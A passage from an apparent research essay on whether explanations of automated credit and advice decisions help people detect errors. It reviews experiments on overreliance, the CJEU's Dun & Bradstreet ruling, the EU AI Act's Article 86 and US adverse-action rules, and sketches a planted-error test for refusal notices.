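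The cue account explains applicants' behavior less well, because they have a lot at stake and should read closely. On the e-commerce platform, both versions of the refusal message gave a reason, so the presence of a reason can't explain why one drew fewer complaints. The argument account explains the difference better, since the added sentence gave customers a reason to think the block was in their interest. It also suggests that applicants will differ in whether they accept the same reason. Someone who is sure she can afford the mortgage is likely to resist a letter that says she owes too much, while someone who already worries about her debts may accept it, even if the figure is wrong.

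Advice users see many cases and usually have a file to compare with the explanation, so the effort account fits them best. It also implies that the more accurate a system becomes, the less an officer gains from checking it. If the AI in the maze study had been wrong 2% of the time instead of 20%, perfect checking at the high rate would have earned one cent per maze instead of ten. Officers may also be open to arguments because they don't know the applicant and often have no firm view.

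### What the experiments can't separate

Better pay reduced overreliance in the mazes, but the cue account also predicts this, because high stakes are supposed to trigger slow thinking. The two accounts differ on unread explanations, which should raise acceptance if they work as cues but have no effect if people are only saving effort. The results with written maze paths favour the effort account, while those from the copier and salad experiments lean towards the cue account.

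The effect of a feeling of understanding is even harder to separate from the effect of arguments, because people will also feel they understand a reason that fits what they already believe. Either effect could explain why people who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores in the recruiting experiment. The charts didn't make the algorithm seem more competent, which is slight evidence against the cue account. The effort account can explain why people didn't compare the bars with the CV, but not why people who saw charts did worse than people who saw none.

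## Do legal rights to an explanation let people find errors?

A rejected loan applicant can check the decision only against what she knows and what the bank tells her, and the bank has little reason to volunteer anything that might prove it wrong. European and American law both require lenders to explain some refusals. Whether an explanation exposes a mistake depends on the kind of mistake and on who chooses the explanation.

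### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on the contract or the agreement, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

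Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions one, and lawyers argued for years about whether a right to it existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

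A mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming it had a trade secret to protect, and lost in October 2019, but it still told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had explained enough, so CK sued again.

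The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. So the explanation was apparently not faithful. The Vienna court's expert thought the agency should give CK her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her verify this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

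The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had sent her. According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people contest automated decisions, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons.

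The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation. The Court also pointed out that people can check the data itself under another part of Article 15, which entitles them to see the personal data an organisation is processing about them.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The authority or court may therefore be able to test whether an explanation is faithful when the applicant can't.

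The EU is now revising the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped this change. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A bank might try to use such a rule against an applicant who wants evidence for a dispute, though contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. Article 22 stays as it is until the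 Council and the European Parliament adopt a final text.

### When a loan officer makes the final decision

If a loan officer decided Aisha's mortgage application with advice from a system, the bank could argue that the decision wasn't "solely" automated, so the GDPR gives her no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many such cases. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

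She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, interprets this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right does.

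A decision shared between a person and a system is harder to explain than an automated one. Huang and Grote point out that a person may misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, so the applicant needs to know how the officer used the system's output. The officer may not know this herself. In the recruiting experiment, people who saw faulty charts stayed closer to the wrong scores. An officer influenced like this might sincerely give the system's mistaken reasons as her own.

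It is also uncertain who can use Article 86 yet. Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Its official text on EUR-Lex delays the start of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change, and formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. Two guides to the amended act, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm that the general starting date remains, but neither discusses Article 86.

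However, the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system. A bank could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 applies to none of them before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone.

Another amended provision, Article 111, may exempt many banks for longer. If a high-risk system was already on the market before Chapter III takes effect, the act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Under a literal reading, a bank that kept using an older scoring system without changing it would owe no explanation under Article 86 even after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Courts may have to decide how these provisions apply together.

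### American credit notices

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants either the main reasons for the refusal or that they have a right to ask for them. Unlike the European rights, it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The regulation requires specific reasons and explicitly rejects a statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank therefore can't send Aisha a placebic letter that tells her only that her application didn't meet its requirements. A purpose explanation alone would also fail, because it gives no reason for her refusal in particular.

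But the notice can be very short. In its comment on the rule, the federal regulator gives "length of residence" as an acceptable reason. The lender need not tell the applicant whether she had lived at her address for too short a time, or what length of residence it had on file. The regulator also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does more to help applicants find false data. If the lender used a report from a credit agency, it must tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it. She could find another person's debts in her file this way, but not a figure that the lender's clerk had mistyped.

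### One refusal, five possible errors

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. This is a reasonable standard for judging whether each kind of explanation would help Aisha.

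Suppose she earns €4,000 a month and pays €1,200 towards her debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. The bank's limit is 40%, so it should not have refused her because of her debts. The table lists five errors that might have led to the refusal and shows whether each kind of explanation would give her grounds for a review.

| What went wrong | Placebic explanation | Purpose explanation | Feature-importance explanation | Counterfactual explanation |
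|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk recorded her income as €2,400 | No | No | If it shows the recorded income or ratio | If it states the income or ratio she needed |
| The software wrongly counted her rent as debt | No | No | If it shows the calculated ratio | If it states the ratio she needed |
| The model overestimated her risk because of a loan that is about to end | No | No | If it names her debts or the ratio | If it concerns her debts or the ratio |
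| The model penalised her for being a woman | No | No | If it includes gender | If it changes her gender |
| The model penalised a women's college | No | No | At most a clue | At most a clue |

With the mistyped income, her recorded ratio is 1,200 / 2,400, or 50%. If the bank tells her it would have approved a ratio of 40% or less, she can work out her own ratio and see that something is wrong. She would also notice a problem if the bank said she needed an income of at least €3,000, because she earns more than that.

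But the bank could express the same counterfactual as a difference and tell Aisha that it would have approved her if she had earned €600 more a month. That is true of the €2,400 on file, but she doesn't know about that figure and would conclude that she needed €4,600. Huang and Grote's example of a typical counterfactual, that a loan would have been approved "if income were $5,000 higher", takes this form. A bank that followed the CJEU's suggestion to tell people how a variation in their data would have changed the result could send the same kind of letter.

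Huang and Grote conclude that asking applicants to confirm that their record is correct is an easier way to find wrong data. In Europe, Aisha could start this check herself by requesting her data, but she would first have to suspect that she needed to.

The mistaken formula is harder to find because every figure on file could be correct. Suppose the bank means to count only loan repayments, but the software adds Aisha's rent of €700, which she will stop paying when she buys a house. Her ratio comes out as 1,900 / 4,000, or 47.5%. She would notice the error if she knew how the bank meant to calculate the ratio and saw either her result or the 40% limit. She would have little reason to suspect it from a letter saying that she needed an income of €4,750. The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" should cover this error, but a bank unaware of the fault may give the formula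 from its manual and believe that it has complied.

To illustrate a mistaken prediction, suppose instead that Aisha really does pay €1,800 a month towards her debts, so her ratio is 45%. Of this, €800 goes to a car loan that ends next month, after which her ratio will be 25%. The rule is sensible and the data are correct, but the model misjudges her risk. If an explanation names the ratio, she can challenge the prediction because she knows when the loan ends. Huang and Grote observe that Yaojun, the vegan patient, would need much more medical knowledge to challenge his.

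If the model penalised Aisha for being a woman, a complete feature-importance explanation would show it. A counterfactual would show it only if the bank had tested what would happen if she were a man. Huang and Grote add that testing each characteristic separately can miss discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *n* characteristics the bank has no right to use, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

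A counterfactual may also help one applicant and not another. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would not have been enough, because he also had to connect his result to his condition and show that the condition had little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs supported the second point. Someone whose health had affected their work could receive the same explanation and have a weaker case.

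A penalty for attending a women's college is the hardest of the five errors to spot. The college might appear in the bar chart, but Aisha would have to recognise it as a substitute for gender. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, charts did not help people recognise that a model using such a substitute was unfair. Aisha would probably need to know how the bank had treated other applicants, which her own explanation wouldn't show.

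A purpose explanation does not expose any of these errors. It would reveal a wrong only if the stated purpose were objectionable, as when Tomaino and colleagues told people that they had singled out participants to get more unpaid work from them.

### Choosing among true explanations

Suppose the bank approves applicants with at least 600 points and Aisha has 590. Compared with the best possible answers, she lost 60 points for her debt-to-income ratio, 40 for her credit history, 30 for changing jobs, 20 for recent credit applications and 15 for being a woman. She would have been approved without any one of these losses, so five simple counterfactuals are true, but only the one about her sex exposes discrimination. A list of the four largest losses would leave out her sex, even though she would have had 605 points as a man.

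Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, a common term in machine learning for one outcome having several true explanations. It matters less when an applicant wants advice on how to succeed next time, because she and the bank may both benefit from that advice. In a dispute their interests conflict. The applicant would benefit from finding a mistake, but the bank that may have made it chooses what to tell her.

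The law leaves the bank considerable freedom. The American regulator's comment forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason, but it doesn't prescribe one method for identifying them. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. These methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same person. The CJEU requires "relevant information", but has not specified which of several true counterfactuals a lender must give.

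One possible rule would require lenders to give the explanation that best conveys why they made the decision. Huang and Grote attribute this rule to the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and find it insufficient. They argue that if an employer would have accepted Kenji had he been white and otherwise the same, he should be able to contest the rejection even if race was not the main reason for it. In Aisha's case, the main reason was her debt ratio, and an accurate account of it would leave out the unlawful 15 points.

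This can happen even when a bank is honest. A program that searches for the smallest change to an application has to define "smallest", and a sensible-looking definition may exclude anything the applicant can't alter. John-Mathews's counterfactuals omitted gender for this reason. Testing explanations for customer satisfaction could also favour such omissions.

Huang and Grote would let applicants choose some of the counterfactuals themselves. Aisha could ask what would have happened if she were a man, or if her income were the amount on her payslip. The bank would have to limit the number of questions, because the answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Many people would also need a case worker to help them decide what to ask. Huang and Grote acknowledge that this would cost money and could conflict with business secrecy. They also warn that people who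 understand a model could learn to game it, which is easier for those who already have advantages.

### Are the rights worth having?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. They wrote that most individuals lack the time and expertise to use such a right, and that it can create an illusion of control. Some of the experiments support this worry. The purpose sentence on the e-commerce platform reduced complaints, and John-Mathews's counterfactual explanations reduced criticism of a sexist refusal.

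However, the e-commerce message would not meet the European or American standard, because it didn't tell customers why the algorithm had blocked their particular purchase. The complaints data are therefore better evidence against weak explanations than against enforceable rights to fuller ones, although a company could still add a soothing sentence to a letter that complies with the law. John-Mathews's result is more troubling, because the CJEU suggested that a similar kind of explanation might be enough. The Court also requires the organisation to make clear which personal data it used. But John-Mathews's participants saw such a list, which included gender, and those who got counterfactuals still criticised the refusal less.

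Explanations are probably more likely to give false comfort when people haven't asked for them, as is often the case with American notices. Someone who requests an explanation under the GDPR is usually already curious or suspicious. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation reassures people who asked for it. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. This would reach people who don't suspect a mistake, but it might also reassure some who should have complained.

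BEUC and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defend the right to an explanation as a basis for complaints and appeals. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's point that the information a person needs depends on which right she wants to use. She has to see the errors in her record to correct it, and the factors behind the decision to challenge discrimination. The five versions of Aisha's refusal illustrate this, since no single kind of explanation reveals all five.

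BEUC also cites a CJEU ruling on a police decision, which said that people need enough information to decide "whether there is any point" in going to court. A good explanation may therefore lead some people not to appeal, by showing them that the refusal was correct. If the right to an explanation works as its defenders intend, explanations should make people more likely to contest wrong decisions than correct ones.

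There is little direct evidence that legal rights to an explanation let people find errors. In John-Mathews's experiment, people wanted to contest the sexist model's refusal more often than the other model's, regardless of the kind of explanation they got. But John-Mathews doesn't report this comparison for people who got no explanation, so the difference might have been just as large without an explanation.

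The right to an explanation might be justified even if it doesn't help people find errors. Huang and Grote cite philosophers who think that self-advocacy alone can't justify the right and that it needs a more basic foundation. Respect for persons could provide one. On this view, a bank that refuses Aisha a loan for a house owes her its reasons because the decision affects her life, even if she can do nothing with them. Experiments can't refute this moral claim, but they suggest that perceived fairness is a poor measure of respect. In one of Tomaino and colleagues' studies, the company that admitted it couldn't explain its algorithm got the lowest ratings despite its candour. An explanation written to stop Aisha from objecting might please her more than such an admission, yet treat her with less respect.

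Other critics would require institutions to justify their systems instead of explaining each decision. Huang and Grote describe two such proposals. Grote and Paulo want independent bodies to establish that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines, and Taylor wants the model's effects on society to be assessed. The experiments partly support these critics, since people often failed to recognise unfairness from explanations of single cases. An auditor with thousands of records could find a penalty for attending a women's college that no applicant would detect.

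But an audit of the model would not find Aisha's mistyped income. If a model is right 95% of the time, the other 5% of people still need a way to challenge its mistakes. Huang and Grote object that these alternatives give individuals no active part in the process. A public justification could also just reassure people. The programming students who read that their grading system was about as accurate as human graders rated it as more accurate, although they could not tell from this whether their own grades were right.

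Some critics of the right to an explanation also argue that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions. This objection is weaker against the American notices, which apply to both human and automated refusals.

### How real disputes differ

John-Mathews's participants imagined being a stranger whose details came from an old German data set. They couldn't have noticed a false salary or a missing repayment, because they had no true figures to compare with the record. The experiment therefore tested how well explanations expose an unlawful criterion, but not how well they expose false data, which real applicants are best placed to find. It may also have made objecting look easier than it is, because participants could say they wished to contest the refusal without filling in a form, paying a lawyer or waiting months for an answer.

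They also had only one explanation and could not follow it up. CK found the contradiction in hers by comparing a favourable score with an unfavourable decision, and then had help from a data protection authority and a court's expert. But more than five years passed between her first court victory and the judgment in Luxembourg, which the Vienna court then still had to apply, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long.

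A dispute can also help people who never read their own explanations. CK's case ended Austria's blanket protection of trade secrets, and A&O Shearman reports that since 27 July 2026 consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act. This makes errors that affect many people easier to correct than errors that affect one. Suppose that each refused applicant has a 1% chance of noticing a faulty formula, independently of the others. If the formula wrongly refuses 300 people, the chance that at least one of them notices is

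1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

That person would still have to complain, and the bank would have to look for others with the same problem. If only Aisha's income is wrong, the chance that anyone affected notices stays at 1%. If no individual explanation gives any sign of the error, as may happen with the women's college, thousands of explanations won't help unless someone compares the decisions.

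## Which explanations and procedures help people find errors?

Aisha's bank could change what it tells applicants, how its loan officers use the system's advice, or how it checks its own decisions. Each change helps if it widens the acceptance gap. Measuring people's satisfaction and trust doesn't show whether it does. Most of the relevant experiments studied people who use a system's advice, and none tested people who had actually been refused something by an automated system.

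### Showing people the evidence

A loan officer who sees only a score and some reasons cannot check the facts behind them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

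One group got only a restatement of the verdict and the AI's certainty. A second group read reasons for the verdict, and a third read which passages had made the AI more or less certain.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict restated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

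The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The gap was wide in all three groups, compared with 10 to 12 points in the used-car experiment. The documents may be the reason, but every group could open them, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Choosing to do more research was also easy, because it didn't require people to commit to a different answer.

All but three people opened at least one document, whereas in earlier studies between 10% and 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. The reasons seem to have replaced some of this checking. Among people who saw only the restated verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. People also used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had deliberately made certainty unrelated to accuracy.

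People may also rely less on a stated reason when they can check it. In Göbel, Niessen and colleagues (2022), *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration*, students looked after a digital library while software suggested files to delete. The software gave a reason for half of its suggestions, such as that the file was a duplicate. In the first experiment, 61 students had no way to check the reasons. The published correlation implies that they accepted about 64% of suggestions with a reason and 8% without one. Using a model that allows for differences between students, the researchers estimated that a reason multiplied a student's odds of accepting a suggestion by about 50.

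In the second experiment, 33 other students could look through the list of files. Giving a reason now multiplied the odds of acceptance by only 1.7. The students checked the list in 70% of cases, but less often as the experiment went on. Göbel and colleagues had also changed some of the reasons, so the chance to check may not explain the whole difference. Every reason in this experiment was true, so it doesn't show whether students would have caught a false one.

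Both experiments tested advice users. The closest equivalent for Aisha would be a notice that prints the income and debts on file.

### Showing people that a decision is unfair

John-Mathews's counterfactual explanations left out gender, so they couldn't reveal that the model had used it. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested counterfactuals that included a protected characteristic. They asked 160 Americans to rate the fairness of predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Half saw predictions from a model trained on racially biased records, and the other half saw predictions from a version with most of that bias removed. Each person rated six predictions, including two for defendants whose race alone determined the biased model's prediction.

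Participants got one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the model in general, one by giving the weight of each factor and the other by giving statistics about past defendants. The other two were about the particular defendant, and described either similar cases or changes that would have led to a different prediction. For example, the prediction for a man named Nolan would have been different if he had been "Caucasian".

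People rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than other predictions, and explanations of the particular case increased this difference more than general explanations did. Counterfactual explanations exposed the problem best, but only to people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view.

The evidence that counterfactuals are best is weak. The main analysis showed no sign that they were especially good at exposing the biased model (*p* = 0.66). Their advantage appeared only when the researchers took people's views on race into account (*p* = 0.03). The predictions that depended on race were also all borderline, with an average model confidence of only 52%, so people may have been reacting partly to how uncertain the predictions looked.

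These participants rated fairness as onlookers, so they had no decision of their own to accept or contest. Still, the results suggest that a bank should state whether an applicant's sex or race changed the outcome, though this wouldn't reveal a penalty for attending a women's college.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) warned people about an AI's ethnic bias by showing them a chart of it. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole alone, with the AI's recommendation, and with both the recommendation and the chart, in an order that varied between people. They agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (56.6%) as without it (58.9%, *p* = 0.305). Accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100.

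The paper nevertheless reports fairer decisions. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of Black and White candidates denied parole. The average difference was smallest with the charts, but people also made the most decisions in that condition. When someone makes only a few decisions, the two shares can differ a lot by chance. The last column of this table shows the average difference for someone who decided every case by coin toss.

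| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported difference | Difference from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The coin tosses reproduce the reported improvement almost exactly, so the study is not good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer, although Daish and colleagues say they found no significant effect from the design in a simulation before the study. The charts also couldn't help people find wrong recommendations, because the researchers had generated the bias figures at random and balanced them across the recommendations.

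### Making people think before they accept

Other designs, known as cognitive forcing, change when people see the advice or how much work they have to do to use it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

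When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary versions followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing versions, they followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time.

Across all the meals, however, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time in the ordinary versions and 57% in the forcing ones. The forcing steps must therefore have made people reject more correct advice. The published averages imply that people followed correct advice about 72% of the time in the ordinary versions and 67% in the forcing ones. The acceptance gap widened from about 8 points to 19, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on correct advice cancelled most of a larger gain on wrong advice.

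People rated the forcing versions as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. With forcing, the rate at which these people followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. For everyone else it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But the share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence that forcing widens inequality between them is weak.

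Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI advice when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing may even have made people more likely to defer to a machine.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), by Bo and colleagues, compared three ways of changing the advice itself. The analysis covers 397 Americans who answered two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw GPT-4o's advice with an explanation and could change their answer. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw one change:

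- a reminder to verify the information;
- coloured highlighting on words the model had been less certain about;
- an explanation that left out the answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table counts only cases where people's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, and the advice counts as right if it would have improved the person's estimate.

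| What people saw | Right advice followed, logic | Wrong advice followed, logic | Gap, logic | Gap, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 22 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0 points |

On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (*p* = 0.04). This result comes from one of many comparisons and is based on two questions, so it needs replicating. No change significantly improved the ratio for the jars. The reminder is easy to add, but Bo and colleagues suspect people would learn to ignore it.

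Leaving out the answer forces people to work it out themselves, which can make them less likely to follow good advice. For the jars, people followed good advice 45% of the time instead of 80%, and spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first answer. Many may have decided that the final calculation wasn't worth the effort. All three changes also made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting made it seem less accurate.

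Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first helped. It didn't prevent overreliance, since people who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions.

Tim Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that cognitive forcing still gives people explanations of only the machine's decision. He proposes that the system instead give people evidence for and against each option so they can weigh the options themselves. A loan officer would see reasons to approve and reasons to refuse, but no recommendation. Because officers would have no recommendation to accept, researchers couldn't use the acceptance gap to measure the result and would have to compare the accuracy of the officers' decisions.

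These forcing steps have no direct equivalent for decision subjects, because the bank has already decided. A bank could ask Aisha to re-enter her income and debts before showing her the figures on file, then point out any differences. These experiments don't show whether that would work.

### Testing a refusal notice before using it

A bank could test whether its refusal notice exposes errors by planting errors and checking whether people find them. Researchers already run this kind of test with people who use AI advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), for example, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted false statements into half of an AI's answers.

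Among the experiments on decision subjects, John-Mathews's had wrongful refusals but no placebic explanation, while Tomaino and colleagues' had a placebic explanation but no report of which refusals were wrong. A better test would combine the two designs:

1. Recruit volunteers and give each one a fictional household's payslips, bills and loan statements. Have them complete a mortgage application from these papers, so that they know the figures.
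2. Refuse everyone. Half of the households really do have too much debt. The others qualify, but the researchers have planted an error, such as a mistyped income.
3. Randomly give each volunteer one of three notices: a bare refusal, a placebic explanation, or the real explanation the bank plans to use. Match the placebic and real notices in length and tone, and describe the right to appeal identically in all three.
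4. Let people contest the refusal by filling in a form that takes ten minutes. Pay them a worthwhile bonus if they overturn a wrong refusal, and nothing if they contest a right one.
5. Record who contests and on what grounds, then compare the shares of right and wrong refusals contested under each notice.

The real notice can be identical for right and wrong refusals. For example, it might state a recorded debt-to-income ratio of 50% and a limit of 40% to two households, one whose true ratio is 50% and one whose true ratio is 30%. If people contest the wrong refusal more often, they must have compared the notice with their papers.

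Each volunteer should get only one notice, because Binns and colleagues found that people react differently once they can compare styles of explanation. Researchers should also repeat the test with other errors, including a wrong formula, an unlawful criterion and a penalty for attending a women's college, because a notice that exposes a mistyped income may hide these.

Suppose the results looked like this:

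| Notice | Right refusals contested | Wrong refusals contested | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Placebic explanation | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Real explanation | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

For refusals, the acceptance gap is the share of wrong refusals that people contest minus the share of right refusals that they contest. The placebic notice shows the effect of merely giving a reason. Here it reduces complaints about both wrong and right refusals, while the content of the real notice leads many more people to contest wrong ones. Without the placebic group, the researchers might attribute the fall in complaints about right refusals to that content.

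A bank that judged notices only by how few complaints they drew would choose the placebic notice. If 5% of refusals were wrong, customers would contest 20.4% of all refusals with the placebic notice, 21.8% with the real one and 30.5% with the bare one. American credit rules prohibit the bank from sending such a notice to real applicants, but counting only complaints could still lead it to choose the least revealing of several lawful notices.

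The bank should decide in advance what counts as a pass. A reasonable rule would require the real notice to widen the gap compared with both other notices and to raise the share of wrong refusals that people contest. Without the second condition, a notice could pass just by discouraging correctly refused people from contesting.

The test would need about 350 volunteers in each of the six groups, or 2,100 for a single type of error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two gaps. Volunteers wouldn't know a fictional household's finances as well as their own, and they wouldn't be losing a house, so the results would be better for ranking notices than for predicting how many real applicants would complain.

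### Checks that don't rely on the applicant

The bank could also look for errors itself by taking a random sample of refusals, including those nobody contested, and comparing each file with the original documents. The experiments on overreliance suggest that reviewers should decide each case before they see the system's decision, though even that may not be enough.

Random checks are good at estimating how common an error is but not at finding everyone it has affected. Suppose 2% of a bank's 10,000 refusals rest on false data. A random sample of 300 would include about six of these on average, and almost certainly at least one. If those six had a common cause, such as a faulty import of salary records, the bank could search for the rest. If they were separate typing mistakes, the check would miss about 194 other people refused on false data.

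The bank can check for an unlawful criterion by changing only an applicant's recorded sex or race and rerunning the model. Dodge and colleagues used this method to find 23 predictions that depended on race in a set of roughly a thousand, without relying on any defendant to notice. To find out whether the model uses an applicant's college as a substitute for gender, the bank would also have to compare approval rates for applicants with similar finances who attended different colleges.

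The bank can detect mistaken predictions only by lending to some people it would normally refuse. It could approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. If the model predicted that 80% would repay and 95% did, the cut-off would be too strict for this group. The bank would lose money on those who defaulted, and it would still refuse most of the others below the cut-off in the meantime.

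These checks can protect people who don't understand their notice, don't read it or don't have time to appeal. But they give applicants no chance to answer, and an applicant may know something that an auditor wouldn't find in the file, such as that her car loan ends next month. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that researchers should study explanations together with people's ability to contest decisions. They say an explanation may not give people a real voice if they have no way to object.

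Yurrita and colleagues want people to be able to contest how an organisation built its system, as well as its decision about them. They propose explaining the reasons for choices made during development, such as why the builders used one source of data and whom it might leave out. Aisha could then ask why the bank considered her college at all, which a list of factors wouldn't tell her.

Their paper proposes the idea but doesn't test it in an experiment. A bank's reasons for its design choices would probably sound sensible and fair, like the sentence about customers' "financial well-being" that reduced complaints on the e-commerce platform. People whom the design had wronged might then object less too. A planted-error test could include this kind of explanation as a fourth notice and measure whether people contest more wrong refusals after reading it.
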